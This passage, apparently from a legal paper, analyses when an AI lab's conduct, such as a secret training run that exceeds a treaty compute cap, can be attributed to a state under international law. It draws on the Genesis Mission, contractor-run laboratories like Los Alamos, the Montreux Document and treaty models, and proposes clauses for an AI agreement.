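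The ministry's behaviour afterwards may also matter. The commission notes that when it is doubtful whether Article 8 applies, a state's later adoption of the conduct under Article 11 can resolve the doubt. It gives as a possible example the capture of the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann by a group of Israelis in Buenos Aires in 1960. Israel's foreign minister called the captors a "volunteer group" and neither admitted nor denied government involvement, but Israel then put him on trial.

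The ministry would not adopt the lab's operation just by reading the stolen files, because Chen and colleagues do not count passive benefit as adoption. They mention a suggestion that a state may adopt a private cyber operation by using its own capabilities to shield the operation from attempts to stop it. The ministry would risk adoption on that basis if its cyber unit helped the lab stay inside the foreign server.

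### Whether a lab that can refuse is under state control

Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for two purposes, even under threat of losing its defence business. Bechrakis's *Code of War* treats this refusal as a private limit on the state's control over military force. The paper is about individuals' criminal responsibility, but a government could use the same point to defend itself against a claim under Article 8, arguing that a company able to turn down the defence secretary can hardly be under the state's control.

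A lab's freedom to refuse work is a good answer to a claim that the whole company is an instrument of the state, but Article 8 concerns only the particular conduct that broke the obligation. A lab might refuse to supply autonomous weapons and, in the same month, agree to train an intelligence model to a ministry's specification. It would be acting on the ministry's instructions when it trained the model, and its refusal to supply weapons would be irrelevant. The paid agents in Nicaragua might also have been free to decline the mining job, but they accepted it.

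Anthropic's two restrictions also limited what the military could do with Claude. They are little evidence of who decides how Anthropic's own staff do the work they have accepted.

A power to refuse matters more if the lab can use it during the operation. OpenAI keeps discretion over safety software that can block a request while the military is using the model. If the military needs the company's cooperation to finish a task, it does not fully control how the task proceeds. But the military may also be able to stop the task, and Chen and colleagues treat the power to frustrate an operation as part of effective control. Since both sides can have that power, a tribunal would have to find out who made the decision that caused the harm. An unused veto would be weak evidence for the government, for the same reason that an unused right to terminate is weak evidence for the complaining state.

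A tribunal would also need to know what the lab could refuse when the conduct took place. Bechrakis points out that companies revise their limits, and that OpenAI dropped its general ban on military uses in 2024. The tribunal should consider the consequences of refusing too, which have become more serious since the D.C. Circuit ruled against Anthropic.

### What secrecy leaves provable

A state that brings an international claim has to prove it. Some writers would shift the burden in cyber cases to the state whose infrastructure the operation came from, because that state can find out the facts more easily. Chen and colleagues conclude that the law has not shifted it. International courts share no single standard of proof, but the International Court of Justice has required "fully conclusive" evidence for exceptionally grave charges, such as genocide. Proving a breach of an AI agreement would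 probably require less, though it is hard to say how much less.

A contract as heavily redacted as OpenAI's with the Pentagon mainly proves that a relationship existed, though the public text may also establish the price and general purpose. Since the Nicaragua judgment, a complaining state has needed more evidence than that. Task orders and a contracting officer's emails would be far better evidence, but they may never appear in the published contract.

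The complaining state can also rely on inference. Chen and colleagues list official statements, expert testimony and digital forensics among the methods of proof, and accept that several pieces of indirect evidence may together support a conclusion. In the case of the secret training run, the state might show that the ministry supplied the chips, that it paid the lab on the day the run began and that its officials visited the data centre every week. The chips and money would resemble American support for the contras. The weekly visits would be better evidence of control, especially if a former employee could testify that the officials decided whether the run continued.

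Sometimes a foreign intelligence service will have a copy of the order itself. An international court might admit it even if the service had obtained it illegally. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the International Court of Justice condemned how Britain had gathered evidence against Albania but still relied on it. Members of Chen's group disagreed about using such evidence outside court. The Chinese members thought that good faith should normally rule it out as a basis for public accusations, while the Europeans would let a state rely on it but hold that state responsible for any illegality in collecting it.

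Using the order could also reveal how the service obtained it. Maddocks observes that this concern often stops governments from publishing their evidence about cyber operations. A government might therefore know that another state's ministry had ordered the secret training run and still decide not to bring a claim, because it would lose a source inside the ministry by presenting the proof.

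## A national AI project: three ways to organise it and what follows for attribution

A government that wants its own advanced AI model could buy one from a lab, hire a company to train it at a state facility, or take over a lab and run it as part of a ministry. Whether the training run counts as an act of the state may depend on which arrangement the government chooses, even if the same people would do the same work in each. The United States has begun a fairly loosely organised national AI project, and several writers have proposed much tighter ones.

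### The Genesis Mission

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order on 24 November 2025. The order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), compares the mission's urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The Genesis Mission, however, is a science programme. *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) describes it as an effort led by the Energy Department to use AI to double scientific productivity within a decade.

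The order nevertheless gives the state a direct role in developing AI. The energy secretary must "establish and operate" a computing platform that can support large-scale model training, and the mission is to train scientific models on federal data. Outside partners can join through cooperative research agreements, subject to vetting and classification rules.

The labs' first commitments were limited. In December 2025, 24 organisations signed memorandums of understanding with the U.S. Department of Energy. The department's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025) lists Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI among them. According to OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025), its memorandum covers information sharing and coordination and leaves projects to later agreements. OpenAI had already installed models on Venado,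 a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, for researchers at the three US nuclear weapons laboratories.

The programme has since grown quickly. *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026) reported in July that federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion to the mission as a whole, which by then spanned 278 projects. In one part of the programme, the labs are subsidising the state. *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026) reported that 11 partners pledged $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits in October, including $1 billion from Nvidia and $200 million from OpenAI.

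South Korea instead runs a competition among teams led by private companies. In August 2025 its science ministry chose five teams, including those led by Naver Cloud, SK Telecom and LG AI Research, to build national AI models. The government supplies computing chips and data, and planned to drop teams after regular evaluations until two remained. It specified the result it wanted, performance close to that of the world's leading models, but leaves the size of each training run largely to the companies.

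### Proposals for a single project

In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across all kinds of thinking. Supporters of closer government involvement often cite security. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) says that China has almost certainly penetrated every leading American lab. Another argument is scale. Berg and Ho (2025) estimate in *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* that a national project could bring forward the growth of training compute by two years.

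*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) is the most useful proposal for questions of attribution because it sets out who would make decisions. It describes a single project under direct US government control, without taking a position on whether there should be one. A board of technical experts, with legal powers from Congress, would approve or reject each new training run.

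Other writers oppose the idea. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that nuclear analogies are leading AI policy astray. The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that both nationalisation and partial public ownership would harm competition and free speech. Ackerman (2026), by contrast, wants the government to take over the companies in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*.

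### How Los Alamos works

A national AI project could also copy the arrangement at Los Alamos, which designs nuclear weapons. The state owns the laboratory and a separate organisation runs it, an arrangement known as government-owned, contractor-operated. Los Alamos and Sandia national laboratories lead 13 projects in Genesis (Horwath, 2026, *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump’s Genesis Mission*).

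The Energy Department owns the Los Alamos site and most of its equipment. Since 2018 the operator has been Triad National Security, a company formed by the research institute Battelle, the University of California and the Texas A&M University System. Triad employs the scientists, who are not federal civil servants. A much smaller office of federal officials oversees the contract.

The department decides the laboratory's missions and budget and authorises its work, while Triad manages the staff and chooses most of the methods. The laboratory's scientists can also propose their own research. The Laboratory Directed Research and Development programme sets aside a small share of the budget for these projects, within limits that the department oversees.

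The government bears most of the financial risk. It reimburses the operator for many legal costs and damages, unless the operator's managers acted in bad faith or committed wilful misconduct. Under the Price-Anderson Act, it also covers the operator's liability for nuclear accidents, up to a limit.

A government's promise to cover a contractor's losses does not determine whether the contractor's acts count as the government's. In *Regents of the University of California v. Doe* (1997), a man sued the university, which then ran another weapons laboratory, for refusing to employ him there. The US Supreme Court held that the federal government's promise to cover the university's losses did not affect whether the university counted as an arm of California. The case concerned US constitutional law, but it also makes sense in international law to distinguish paying for a wrong from committing it,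 as we do with insurers.

### What nuclear treaties do about contractors

Nuclear treaties have mostly made it unnecessary to settle the legal status of the laboratories. The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty requires each party "to prohibit, to prevent, and not to carry out" the tests it covers at any place under that party's jurisdiction or control. If Los Alamos had carried out a banned test on American territory, other states could have complained without first proving that the laboratory's operator acted for the United States.

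Governments have also treated the use of a laboratory's work as the state's own affair. In 1954, fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific injured the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Los Alamos, then operated by the University of California, had designed the bomb. The United States paid Japan $2 million the next year without accepting legal liability, and both governments treated the test as American. The case is limited evidence about contractors, because a military task force conducted the test and Article 4 would have covered it anyway.

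Nuclear research is more like an AI training run than a bomb test is. The model Additional Protocol, which the International Atomic Energy Agency uses to strengthen nuclear inspections, requires states to declare certain nuclear research that they fund, specifically authorise or control, or that others carry out on their behalf. Funding alone can therefore create a duty to declare, but this does not necessarily mean that the funded scientists act for the state. The protocol also requires states to declare some sensitive research that has no such connection to the government.

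### A training run that exceeds a cap

Suppose several states agree that none of them will use more than 10^27 computing operations to train a model. A ministry in one of these states wants a stronger model for its scientists. The managers of an AI lab plan a run just below the cap, but the model is still improving at the planned stopping point, so they let the run continue to 1.3 × 10^27 operations. No official ordered the extra training or knows about it.

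The promise covers only the states' own acts, so another state has to show that the run was an act of the ministry's state. The Montreux Document's two military routes to attribution do not apply, because no soldiers are involved.

#### The ministry buys access

In this design, the lab trains the model in its own data centre and sells access to many customers. The ministry is one customer and also pays half the computing bill. South Korea's programme has some of these features, because private teams there build models with public computing.

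The run would not be attributable to the state. The lab is a private company, training a general model is ordinary commercial work, and nobody in the government asked for the extra operations. Using government-owned chips would make little difference, since the United States also supplied equipment to the contras and the International Court of Justice did not attribute their conduct to it.

A single conversation between the lab and an official could change whether a training run is attributable to the state. Suppose the lab must ask the official to release the last part of the subsidy and states how large the finished run will be. If the official only approves the payment, he or she has allowed and financed the run, but the lab still decides to carry it out. If the official replies that the ministry needs the stronger model and that the lab must train past the cap, the lab is acting on the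 state's instructions.

The state could also become responsible by adopting the run. If ministers learned that the run had passed the cap and decided that it should continue, the continuing run could become an act of the state. Iran's leaders made the same kind of decision about the embassy occupation in Tehran. Using the finished model would not normally amount to adoption.

#### A contractor runs the ministry's facility

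Now suppose the ministry owns the data centre and hires the lab to operate it, as the Energy Department hires Triad. The lab's staff train a model only when the ministry issues a work order for it, and the order for this model specifies a size below the cap.

The contractor would probably not be a state organ. In *United States v. New Mexico* (1982), the US Supreme Court allowed New Mexico to tax contractors that worked for the Energy Department at Sandia and Los Alamos, because they were separate from the government. International law can treat a body as an organ despite its domestic status, but the International Court of Justice requires "complete dependence" on the state. A company created only to run one government facility comes closer to complete dependence than most military contractors do, but its owners can give up the contract and its managers make real decisions, including the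 decision that broke the cap.

Delegated authority is a more promising basis for attribution. US law forbids private parties to make nuclear weapons except as part of the government's authorised programme, so the operator of Los Alamos does work there that it could not lawfully do for itself. This is strong evidence that the function is governmental, but no comparable law reserves large AI training runs to the US government.

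The answer would change if the law that created the project reserved all training runs above, say, 10^26 operations to the state and empowered the contractor to perform them. Training at the facility would then be a governmental function, and the run would be attributable to the state even though the managers exceeded the work order. Without such a law, state ownership of the building and exclusive use of the model would support the claim of attribution but might not be enough to establish it.

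Under Article 8, the work order is evidence against attribution because the ministry asked for a smaller run. A complaining state could answer that the extra training was incidental to the task, since the managers were still trying to build the model the ministry had ordered. That argument is reasonable, but it would be hard to sustain if the order stated the cap clearly.

A claim based on control could still hold despite the disobedience, depending on what the ministry's officials did at the site. If they approved each stage, checked the computing totals every day and decided when to stop earlier runs, the ministry might have had effective control of this run. It would not have had effective control if they only read a quarterly report. Research that the contractor's scientists had chosen themselves would be harder still to attribute to the state on this basis, even though the state owned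 all the chips.

#### The lab becomes part of the ministry

In the last design, the government abolishes the company and makes the managers civil servants. The run is attributable to the state under Article 4. The complaining state does not have to produce a work order or evidence of control, and the state is responsible even if the ministry's rules prohibited the extra training.

If the lab became a state organ, its commercial work would also be attributable to the state. Under the International Law Commission's commentary, it doesn't matter that a state organ's conduct is commercial, so training a chatbot for paying customers would be an act of the state. An employee who secretly trained a model for a private business at night might still fall outside Article 4, because they would not be acting in an official capacity.

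Attribution on this basis requires the lab to have become a state organ, which nationalisation does not always achieve. A government could buy every share and leave the lab as a separate company with its own staff. Unless domestic law or practice made that company part of the state, the complaining state would have to rely on Articles 5, 8 and 11 instead.

The table gives the likely answers on the original facts, followed by what could change them.

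| Route | Ministry buys access | Contractor runs the ministry's facility | Lab is part of the ministry |
|---|---|---|---|
| State organ (Article 4) | No | Unlikely | Yes |
| Delegated authority (Article 5) | No | Doubtful; yes if the law reserves such runs to the state and empowers the contractor | Not needed |
| Instructions (Article 8) | No; yes if an official orders the larger run | Unlikely; yes if the work order requires the larger run | Not needed |
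| Direction or control (Article 8) | No | Possible if officials manage the run closely | Not needed |
| Later adoption (Article 11) | No; possible if officials learn of the excess and decide to continue | No; possible on the same facts | Not needed |

### Why money alone is not enough

Funding lets a lab train a model but does not determine which model it trains or whether it respects a cap. If payment were enough to attribute the recipient's conduct to the state, a government would be responsible for what every subsidised university and farm did with its grant.

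Genesis shows another problem with a test based on money. A lab can donate computing resources to a government programme and still carry out a particular task on an official's orders. OpenAI has pledged $200 million in resources to Genesis, so a complaining state that looked only at the direction of payment would find the lab supporting the government and could miss such orders.

Public shareholdings raise the same issue. *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026) covers a report that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had suggested that leading labs each give the government 5 per cent of their equity. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a public stake of 50 per cent in large AI companies. The government is already the largest shareholder of the chipmaker Intel, according to Bloomberg Government's *Creeping Control of Military Industry Unsettles Some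 Lawmakers* (2026). As with any state-owned company, the complaining state would still have to show that the government used its stake to bring about the run.

Government funding is stronger evidence that a state directed a lab's work when the terms are more specific. A general grant for AI research proves very little, but a payment due only when a named training run reaches 1.3 × 10^27 operations is close to a written order for that run.

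### Security clearances and seconded officials

A security clearance lets its holder see secrets, but it doesn't authorise them to act for the state or put their work under the state's command. The Genesis order requires vetting for outside collaborators who use the programme's resources, and many of them will be university researchers, who are plainly not officials.

Clearances may still help to prove a claim. If only cleared staff worked on the training run, the project probably used classified material, and the ministry probably knew something about it. A threat to withdraw the staff's clearances unless the lab continued training would matter much more, because such pressure could show direction.

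Seconding an official to a lab can change the attribution, depending on the official's job. If the ministry sends an engineer to observe the training run and report back, the engineer's reports are acts of the state, but the training is still the lab's. If the ministry instead gives the engineer authority to decide how long the run lasts, and the engineer extends it past the cap, a state organ has made the decision and the lab's staff have carried out its instructions.

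The engineer might also work as an ordinary researcher under the lab's managers. The ministry could then say that the engineer was acting for the lab, even though the government paid the engineer's salary. Article 6, on officials on loan, would not settle this, because it covers only organs that one state places at the disposal of another. A tribunal would have to decide whose authority the engineer was using.

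The expert board that Hastings-Woodhouse proposes would have a similar effect. In a government-run project, a board that approves a training run above the cap decides what the state's own project does next, whereas a regulator that licenses a private lab's run only permits someone else's project. The board would therefore make the state's responsibility easier to establish, but it would also give the state a chance to stop the breach. If the lab's managers concealed the run's true size from the board, its approval would not count as an instruction to exceed the cap.

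### Compulsory powers

The US government can sometimes order a company to do defence work under the Defense Production Act. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, distinguishes the act's ordinary use, which puts the government's order ahead of other customers', from its much less tested powers to make a company accept a contract and to allocate goods and services. When he wrote in February, Congress's latest extension of the act ran to September 2026.

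These powers alone do not affect attribution, since almost every company in the country could receive such an order. A priority order for access to an existing model would not affect it much either, because it would determine whom the lab must serve first but include no instructions about training.

An order to train a new model above the cap would be excellent evidence of government instructions under Article 8. It would identify the conduct, come from a state organ and carry criminal penalties for refusal. A lab that trained the model under protest would still be acting on those instructions.

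It is unclear whether American law allows such an order. Rozenshtein thinks forcing Anthropic to retrain its model looks more like demanding a new product than changing the terms for an existing one, and the act does not clearly authorise that. By default, the regulations let a company reject an order for something it does not supply. This uncertainty matters little for attribution once the lab has complied, because Article 8 does not require the order to be lawful under domestic law.

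Allocation is more complicated. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that a government might use the act to take so much of the country's computing that no frontier run could happen outside its own project, though lawyers dispute whether it could do this. Every large run would then need the government's cooperation. Washington rationed copper and aluminium under the same act during the Korean War, and the factories that received a share did not become part of the government. A run would still be the lab's own if officials allocated chips to the lab and let it decide what to train, but it would be attributable to the state if they allocated the chips for one specified run above the cap and required the lab to carry it out.

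## State duties without attribution, and clauses an AI agreement could use

A government can break international law by how it handles a company's conduct, even if that conduct is not attributable to it. In 2007 the International Court of Justice refused to attribute the Srebrenica massacre to Serbia, although Serbia had financed and supplied the Bosnian Serb forces. The court still held Serbia responsible for failing to prevent the massacre, because its leaders had influence over those forces, knew of the danger and could not show that they had tried to avert it. States have similar duties regarding the companies they hire or host, though the harm involved is usually much less serious.

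### Duties of hiring states and home states

Statement 3 of the Montreux Document, as published by the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs, sets out how a contracting state must make the companies it hires respect humanitarian law. The state must ensure that the company's staff know the law and have suitable training. It must also take appropriate measures to prevent violations, and use regulations, penalties or the courts to suppress any that occur.

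A ministry that sends a lab's engineers to a targeting headquarters should train them in the rules on attacks. If officers report that the system keeps mistaking clinics for arms stores, the ministry has to respond, whether or not the engineers' work is attributable to the state. Poor supervision makes it harder to prove state control under Article 8, but it is also evidence that the state breached its own duties. One example is the Army's failure to properly supervise CACI's interrogators at Abu Ghraib.

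Statement 14 places a similar but slightly lighter duty on home states, which must spread knowledge of humanitarian law among their companies but need not ensure that the companies' staff are trained. If an American lab works for the British army, both governments owe a duty. The British government can inspect the work and end the contract, while the American government can use export rules and criminal law. Boutin sees a risk that governments will blame one another and claim that they cannot regulate companies that operate across borders. Boutin does not accept this as an excuse, because each state must take reasonable care over the companies within its own jurisdiction.

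Human rights duties matter more in peacetime, for example when a lab runs a surveillance system for a domestic agency. Under Statements 4 and 15, hiring and home states must in some circumstances take measures to prevent contractors' misconduct, investigate it and give victims a remedy. *Commentary on Part I of the Montreux Document* relies on the UN Human Rights Committee, which wrote in 2004 that a state may violate rights by failing to exercise due diligence over harm that private persons cause. But it notes that the United States and Israel deny that certain human rights treaties apply outside their territory. On that view, people abroad could not rely on those treaties against the United States if an American lab sorted their calls.

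### Legal review of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. A state that skips this review is in breach even if the weapon never harms anyone. The United States has not ratified the protocol. Pentagon policy requires legal reviews of weapons, but breaking that policy would not in itself violate international law.

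Boutin would require more than a single review. Under her "compliance by design" approach, states would build their legal obligations into military AI throughout its development. A state that buys a system would have to ask the supplier for information and test the system itself, and secrecy or technical complexity would not excuse it from either duty. If the state could not make the system comply with the law, it would have to stop the project or give people a larger part in the decisions. Boutin concedes that principles such as proportionality may be impossible to express in code. The duty to ask and test is easier to defend, because a lawyer cannot review a model without knowing how it behaves.

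Frequent updates make such reviews difficult. Claude Gov did not change after delivery, so government lawyers could in principle have examined each version before the Pentagon accepted it. OpenAI may update its safety software while the military is using its models. If an update changed which buildings a system presented as targets, the earlier review would no longer describe the system in use. A contract could require the lab to announce such updates and let the ministry delay them, with an exception for urgent security repairs.

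### What a complaining state has to prove

The table compares a claim that a lab's conduct was the state's own with a claim that the state failed to prevent it.

| | The lab's conduct was the state's | The state failed to prevent the lab's conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful conduct | What the lab did | What the government did not do |
| Connection to the lab | One of the routes to attribution | Jurisdiction or influence over the lab |
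| Officials' knowledge | Not a general requirement | Usually that they knew, or should have known, of the danger |
| Main defence | The lab acted on its own account | The government took reasonable measures |

In a 1925 case cited in the commentary on the Montreux Document, an arbitral commission held Mexico liable for failing to pursue an American's killer diligently, which it treated as a separate wrong from the murder. A state can owe much less for such a failure than for the harm itself. In 2007 the International Court of Justice did not order Serbia to pay compensation for failing to prevent the Srebrenica massacre, because Bosnia had not proved that Serbian action would have averted it.

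Evidence is often easier to find when the claim is that a state failed to prevent harm. A complaining state may be able to show from public sources that a government has no licensing law, no inspectors and no penalty for exceeding a limit. The secret contract would help but would not be necessary. The court tied Serbia's duty to its capacity to influence the people who committed the massacre. A government that is a lab's customer also has influence, because it can demand records, send inspectors and withhold payment. Even if the contract is too vague to prove that the ministry instructed the lab, it might still prove that the ministry could have stopped the lab.

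However, reasonable effort is a defence. A government that licenses large training runs, inspects data centres and prosecutes offenders has probably met a duty of due diligence, even if one lab deceives the inspectors.

None of these duties clearly covers the secret training run. Humanitarian law and human rights law do not limit the size of AI models, so a training run may violate neither. Under the *Corfu Channel* case, a state also must not knowingly let its territory be used for acts contrary to other states' rights. But if the governments promised only to restrict their own training, a private run probably would not violate another state's rights.

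In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), Druzin, Boute and Ramsden argue that states already have a duty to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. They combine the right to life with the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty is no reason to delay action against a potentially serious and irreversible harm. Their argument depends on the precautionary principle being a general principle of international law, and they acknowledge that its exact legal content remains disputed. Even if they are right, a general duty to regulate would not specify which training runs a government must forbid, so an AI agreement would have to specify them.

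### Montreux's good practices in a lab contract

Part Two of the Montreux Document contains 23 good practices for contracting states. They are not binding, but a tribunal could use them as a guide to what a careful customer does. The table adapts the main groups of practices to AI labs and compares them with what is publicly known about the American contracts.

| Montreux recommendation | Equivalent for an AI lab | American contracts so far |
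|---|---|---|
| Decide which services to keep in government hands | Reserve the approval of targets, surveillance and very large training runs for officials | Partly met: US law reserves some functions, but the published terms set few limits on embedded engineers' tasks |
| Check the company's record, finances, training and internal controls | Examine its security, past incidents, safety tests and protection for whistleblowers | Little public evidence of such criteria |
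| Put legal duties, penalties and rules for subcontractors into the contract | Require the lab to respect training limits and pass the same duties to cloud providers | Largely unknown; the published terms focus on how the military may use the models |
| Monitor performance with enough staff and independent audits | Give auditors access to computing records and model versions | Unclear, because OpenAI's oversight section is secret |
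| Disclose general information about contracts and incidents | Publish the customer, price, purpose and serious failures | Poorly met |

When deciding what to outsource, a government should consider whether the work could draw a company's staff into direct participation in hostilities. This could happen gradually to embedded engineers. An engineer might arrive to install a model and end up operating it during an attack because nobody else knows how. The contract should therefore name the tasks that only soldiers may perform, and the military should train enough soldiers to perform them.

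Some of the Montreux Document's criteria for selecting contractors need only small changes to apply to AI labs. The document recommends checking a contractor's weapons records, and a ministry could check a lab's records of chips, model versions and completed training runs. It also recommends checking whether the company can pay for harm it causes, which matters at least as much for a start-up supplying models as for a firm supplying guards.

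The Pentagon's known methods have a weakness at this stage, because under the July 2025 agreements the labs forecast the risks of their own future models. Heidy Khlaaf has objected to this conflict of interest, and her objection is consistent with the document's preference for independent audits. The Pentagon may also test models in ways it has not disclosed. Anthropic was excluded in 2026 because it refused to accept a contract term, so its exclusion is little evidence of how carefully the Pentagon compares labs' safety records.

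The Montreux Document suggests using a contract's price and duration as incentives. A bonus for delivering the strongest model by a certain date could push a lab to exceed a training limit. A better contract would hold back the final payment until an auditor had confirmed the size of the training run. The document also recommends that subcontractors meet equivalent requirements, so a lab that trains on another company's cloud would have to make that company keep and disclose the relevant records.

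Transparency is the clearest failure. The Montreux Document lets governments redact contracts for national security, so it allows parts of OpenAI's agreement to be kept secret. It is harder to justify a system in which The Intercept had to sue for basic documents and OpenAI's contract with Cyber Command went largely unnoticed. The government could publish a list of the contracts without publishing the contracts themselves, and report serious incidents to Congress.

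Part Two was written for a customer that wants to restrain its contractor, but in the best-known American negotiations, the lab wanted more restrictions than the Pentagon did. A clause requiring Anthropic to obey humanitarian law would have done little to restrain the Pentagon's own use of Claude. Lab contracts therefore need terms that Part Two barely considers, such as a right to refuse unlawful requests without penalty and an independent official to whom the lab can report them.

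### A restatement of existing law

Governments could begin with a Montreux Document for AI, a non-binding text confirming that the ordinary rules of state responsibility apply to labs. This would probably be the quickest option, as the Montreux negotiations took less than three years. Both the United States and China took part in them. As with Montreux, endorsement would make it harder for a government to deny later that the law applies to the companies it hires.

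A restatement cannot repair weak rules. The state complaining about the secret training run would still have to prove attribution under one of the existing rules. A restatement could even weaken that state's position if governments copied the Montreux Document's parenthetical explanations and a tribunal treated them as limits. It would work best as a supplement to a binding agreement, giving examples of lab activities that count as governmental and of evidence that would show control.

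### A list of work that governments may not outsource

The main model for such a list is the UN draft instrument on military contractors, and its history shows that this approach can take a long time. The UN Human Rights Council adopted *Open-Ended Intergovernmental Working Group* (2010), which created the first group to consider binding rules, by 32 votes to 12. The United States and the United Kingdom voted against it. Switzerland, which had led the Montreux process, abstained, as did Norway and the Maldives.

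A preamble drafted for that group, in a UN Human Rights Council document, expressed concern about outsourcing "inherently State functions". The effort did not produce a treaty, and the council set up a new group in 2017. The new group's mandate was to develop a framework "without prejudging the nature thereof" (UN Human Rights Council, 2022), which left open whether the framework would be binding.

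Tóth (2025), in *Current international efforts to regulate private military and security companies*, found that governments still had not agreed on this. Some states also objected that the meaning of "State functions" was inconsistent, so the fourth draft replaced the term with a short list of "Prohibited Activities", such as combat.

The text has kept changing. The fifth draft appeared in October 2025, and Privacy International (2026) quotes a revised version dated 27 March 2026. The revised version, like the March 2025 draft, counts intelligence as a military or security service, and it expressly covers operational support in cyberspace. Privacy International wants it to mention digital surveillance and AI explicitly. Global Survivors Fund's *Towards an international legal framework* (2025) gives October 2026 as the end of the group's mandate, so work after that would need another extension.

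Delegations in these talks have also disagreed about new technology. Mosidze (2025), in *Weapons, Private Military and Security Companies, and International Law*, explains that the fifth draft would bar contractors from using weapons that international law prohibits. The draft lists examples, including cyber weapons, in square brackets, which usually mark disputed text. Several delegations wanted to delete the bracketed words.

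States have several reasons to resist binding rules on contractors. They depend on the companies, as the United States did in Iraq, and disagree about which work a government must do itself. Tóth adds that some states use contractors as proxies or as cheaper alternatives to soldiers, and suggests that many are comfortable with non-binding rules. These motives would probably be stronger with AI, because no army can easily replace a frontier lab.

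A list of activities that governments may not outsource makes attribution unnecessary in many cases. If an agreement barred governments from outsourcing training runs above a certain size, a ministry would break it by signing a contract for such a run. Because the ministry is a state organ, the complaining state would not have to prove who controlled the lab.

But such a ban would leave governments with three unattractive choices: nationalise a lab, build their own or do without the model. It would also not cover a private training run that no government had ordered. A narrower list could reserve only decisions for the state, not the technical work. For example, a lab could train the model, but only an official could approve a run above the limit. This would be more realistic, and the approval would be an act of the state.

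### Treating government contract work as state conduct

An agreement could treat whatever a lab does under a government contract as the government's own conduct for the purposes of the agreement. States may adopt such a rule because the ILC Articles allow special rules to displace them (Article 55). The secret training run would then be the state's act once the complaining state had proved that the lab carried it out under the defence contract. It would not matter whether the lab had disobeyed the ministry or whether training was a governmental function.

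This option closely fits the problem that military contractors exposed. A government that benefits from a company's work could no longer avoid responsibility by supervising the company badly. The option would also give the government a strong reason to put training limits, audits and penalties into the contract.

Deciding which work is "under" the contract is difficult. Labs sell much the same model to everyone, so attributing its training to every government that bought access would be unreasonable. The clause could cover only work that the contract requires or specifically pays for. Governments might then avoid written orders and rely on grants, informal requests or promises of later purchases. To limit this, the clause could also cover work done at an official's request, though informal requests would be hard to prove.

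### Responsibility for all national activities

The 1967 Outer Space Treaty goes much further. Under Article VI, states bear international responsibility for "national activities in outer space", whether government agencies or private bodies carry them out. The appropriate state must also authorise private activities and continue to supervise them. The article was a compromise between the Soviet Union, which had wanted to restrict space activities to states, and the United States, which wanted to allow companies to take part.

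A case from 2018 resembles the secret training run. Swarm Technologies, an American start-up, launched four satellites on an Indian rocket after the US Federal Communications Commission had refused permission because it feared that such small satellites would be hard to track. Swarm later paid $900,000 to settle with the commission. Article VI gave the United States a reason to police the company even though no official had wanted the launch.

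An equivalent clause for AI would make each state responsible for its labs' training runs, with or without a government contract. The complaining state would have to prove only that the run took place, exceeded the limit and was a national activity of the other state. This is the strongest option against governments that use private companies to avoid responsibility.

It is also the hardest to accept. In 1967 governments carried out nearly all space activity, so accepting responsibility for private companies added little to their obligations. Private companies now do most frontier AI training, and a government could be responsible for a run that it had made every reasonable effort to stop. Boutin discusses a related idea, strict liability for military AI, under which taking care is not a complete defence. Strict liability would require new rules, and Boutin points to existing work on environmental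 damage from hazardous activities as a precedent.

An AI agreement would also need clearer wording than Article VI. The treaty does not define "national activities" or explain which state is the "appropriate" one. Lawyers disagree about whether the article attributes private conduct to the state or makes the state answer for it in some other way. An American lab might train a model in Norway on another company's chips, so the agreement could make both the lab's home state and the state hosting the data centre responsible. That would make it harder for a lab to escape by moving its work abroad.

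### A duty to prevent prohibited training by anyone

Arms control treaties offer a more familiar model. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention requires each party to prohibit and prevent the development of biological weapons on its territory and anywhere else under its jurisdiction or control. The Partial Test Ban Treaty also contains a duty to prohibit and prevent. An AI agreement could use the same wording for training runs above a limit.

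Governments already accept such duties, and the clause would cover private labs without making everything they do an act of the state. But it could easily become a promise to try. A government accused over the secret training run might reply that it had passed a law, warned the labs and known nothing about the run. Drafters should therefore list minimum measures: licences for large runs, reports from data centres, inspections, criminal penalties and protection for employees who report violations. A state that omitted one of these would be in breach before anyone exceeded the limit.

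The Biological Weapons Convention also shows that a good clause can achieve little without inspections. The Soviet Union joined the treaty and then ran a huge secret weapons programme, partly through Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. Other governments lacked the means to prove what was happening. Attribution was not the obstacle, since the programme belonged to the state.

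### Whether broad attribution would discourage oversight

Article 8 already gives governments a reason not to manage the labs they hire too closely, since doing so can amount to effective control. A ministry could respond by sending fewer inspectors and asking fewer questions.

A broader rule would not necessarily make this worse. If responsibility depends on a contract, a government that has signed one gains nothing by ignoring what the lab does. Its safest course is to inspect the lab and stop any violation early. But a government might instead decide not to sign, and so lose the access a customer has. Making governments responsible for all national activities would remove the incentive not to sign too, because the government would be responsible for the lab with or without a contract.

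The more serious danger is that a government automatically responsible for a lab's violation may prefer to conceal it, even if its own inspectors were the first to find it. An agreement could reduce this danger by treating promptly disclosed violations more leniently. For example, a state that reported an excessive run within a few days and shut it down could owe the other parties an inspection and a guarantee against repetition, but face no further penalty.

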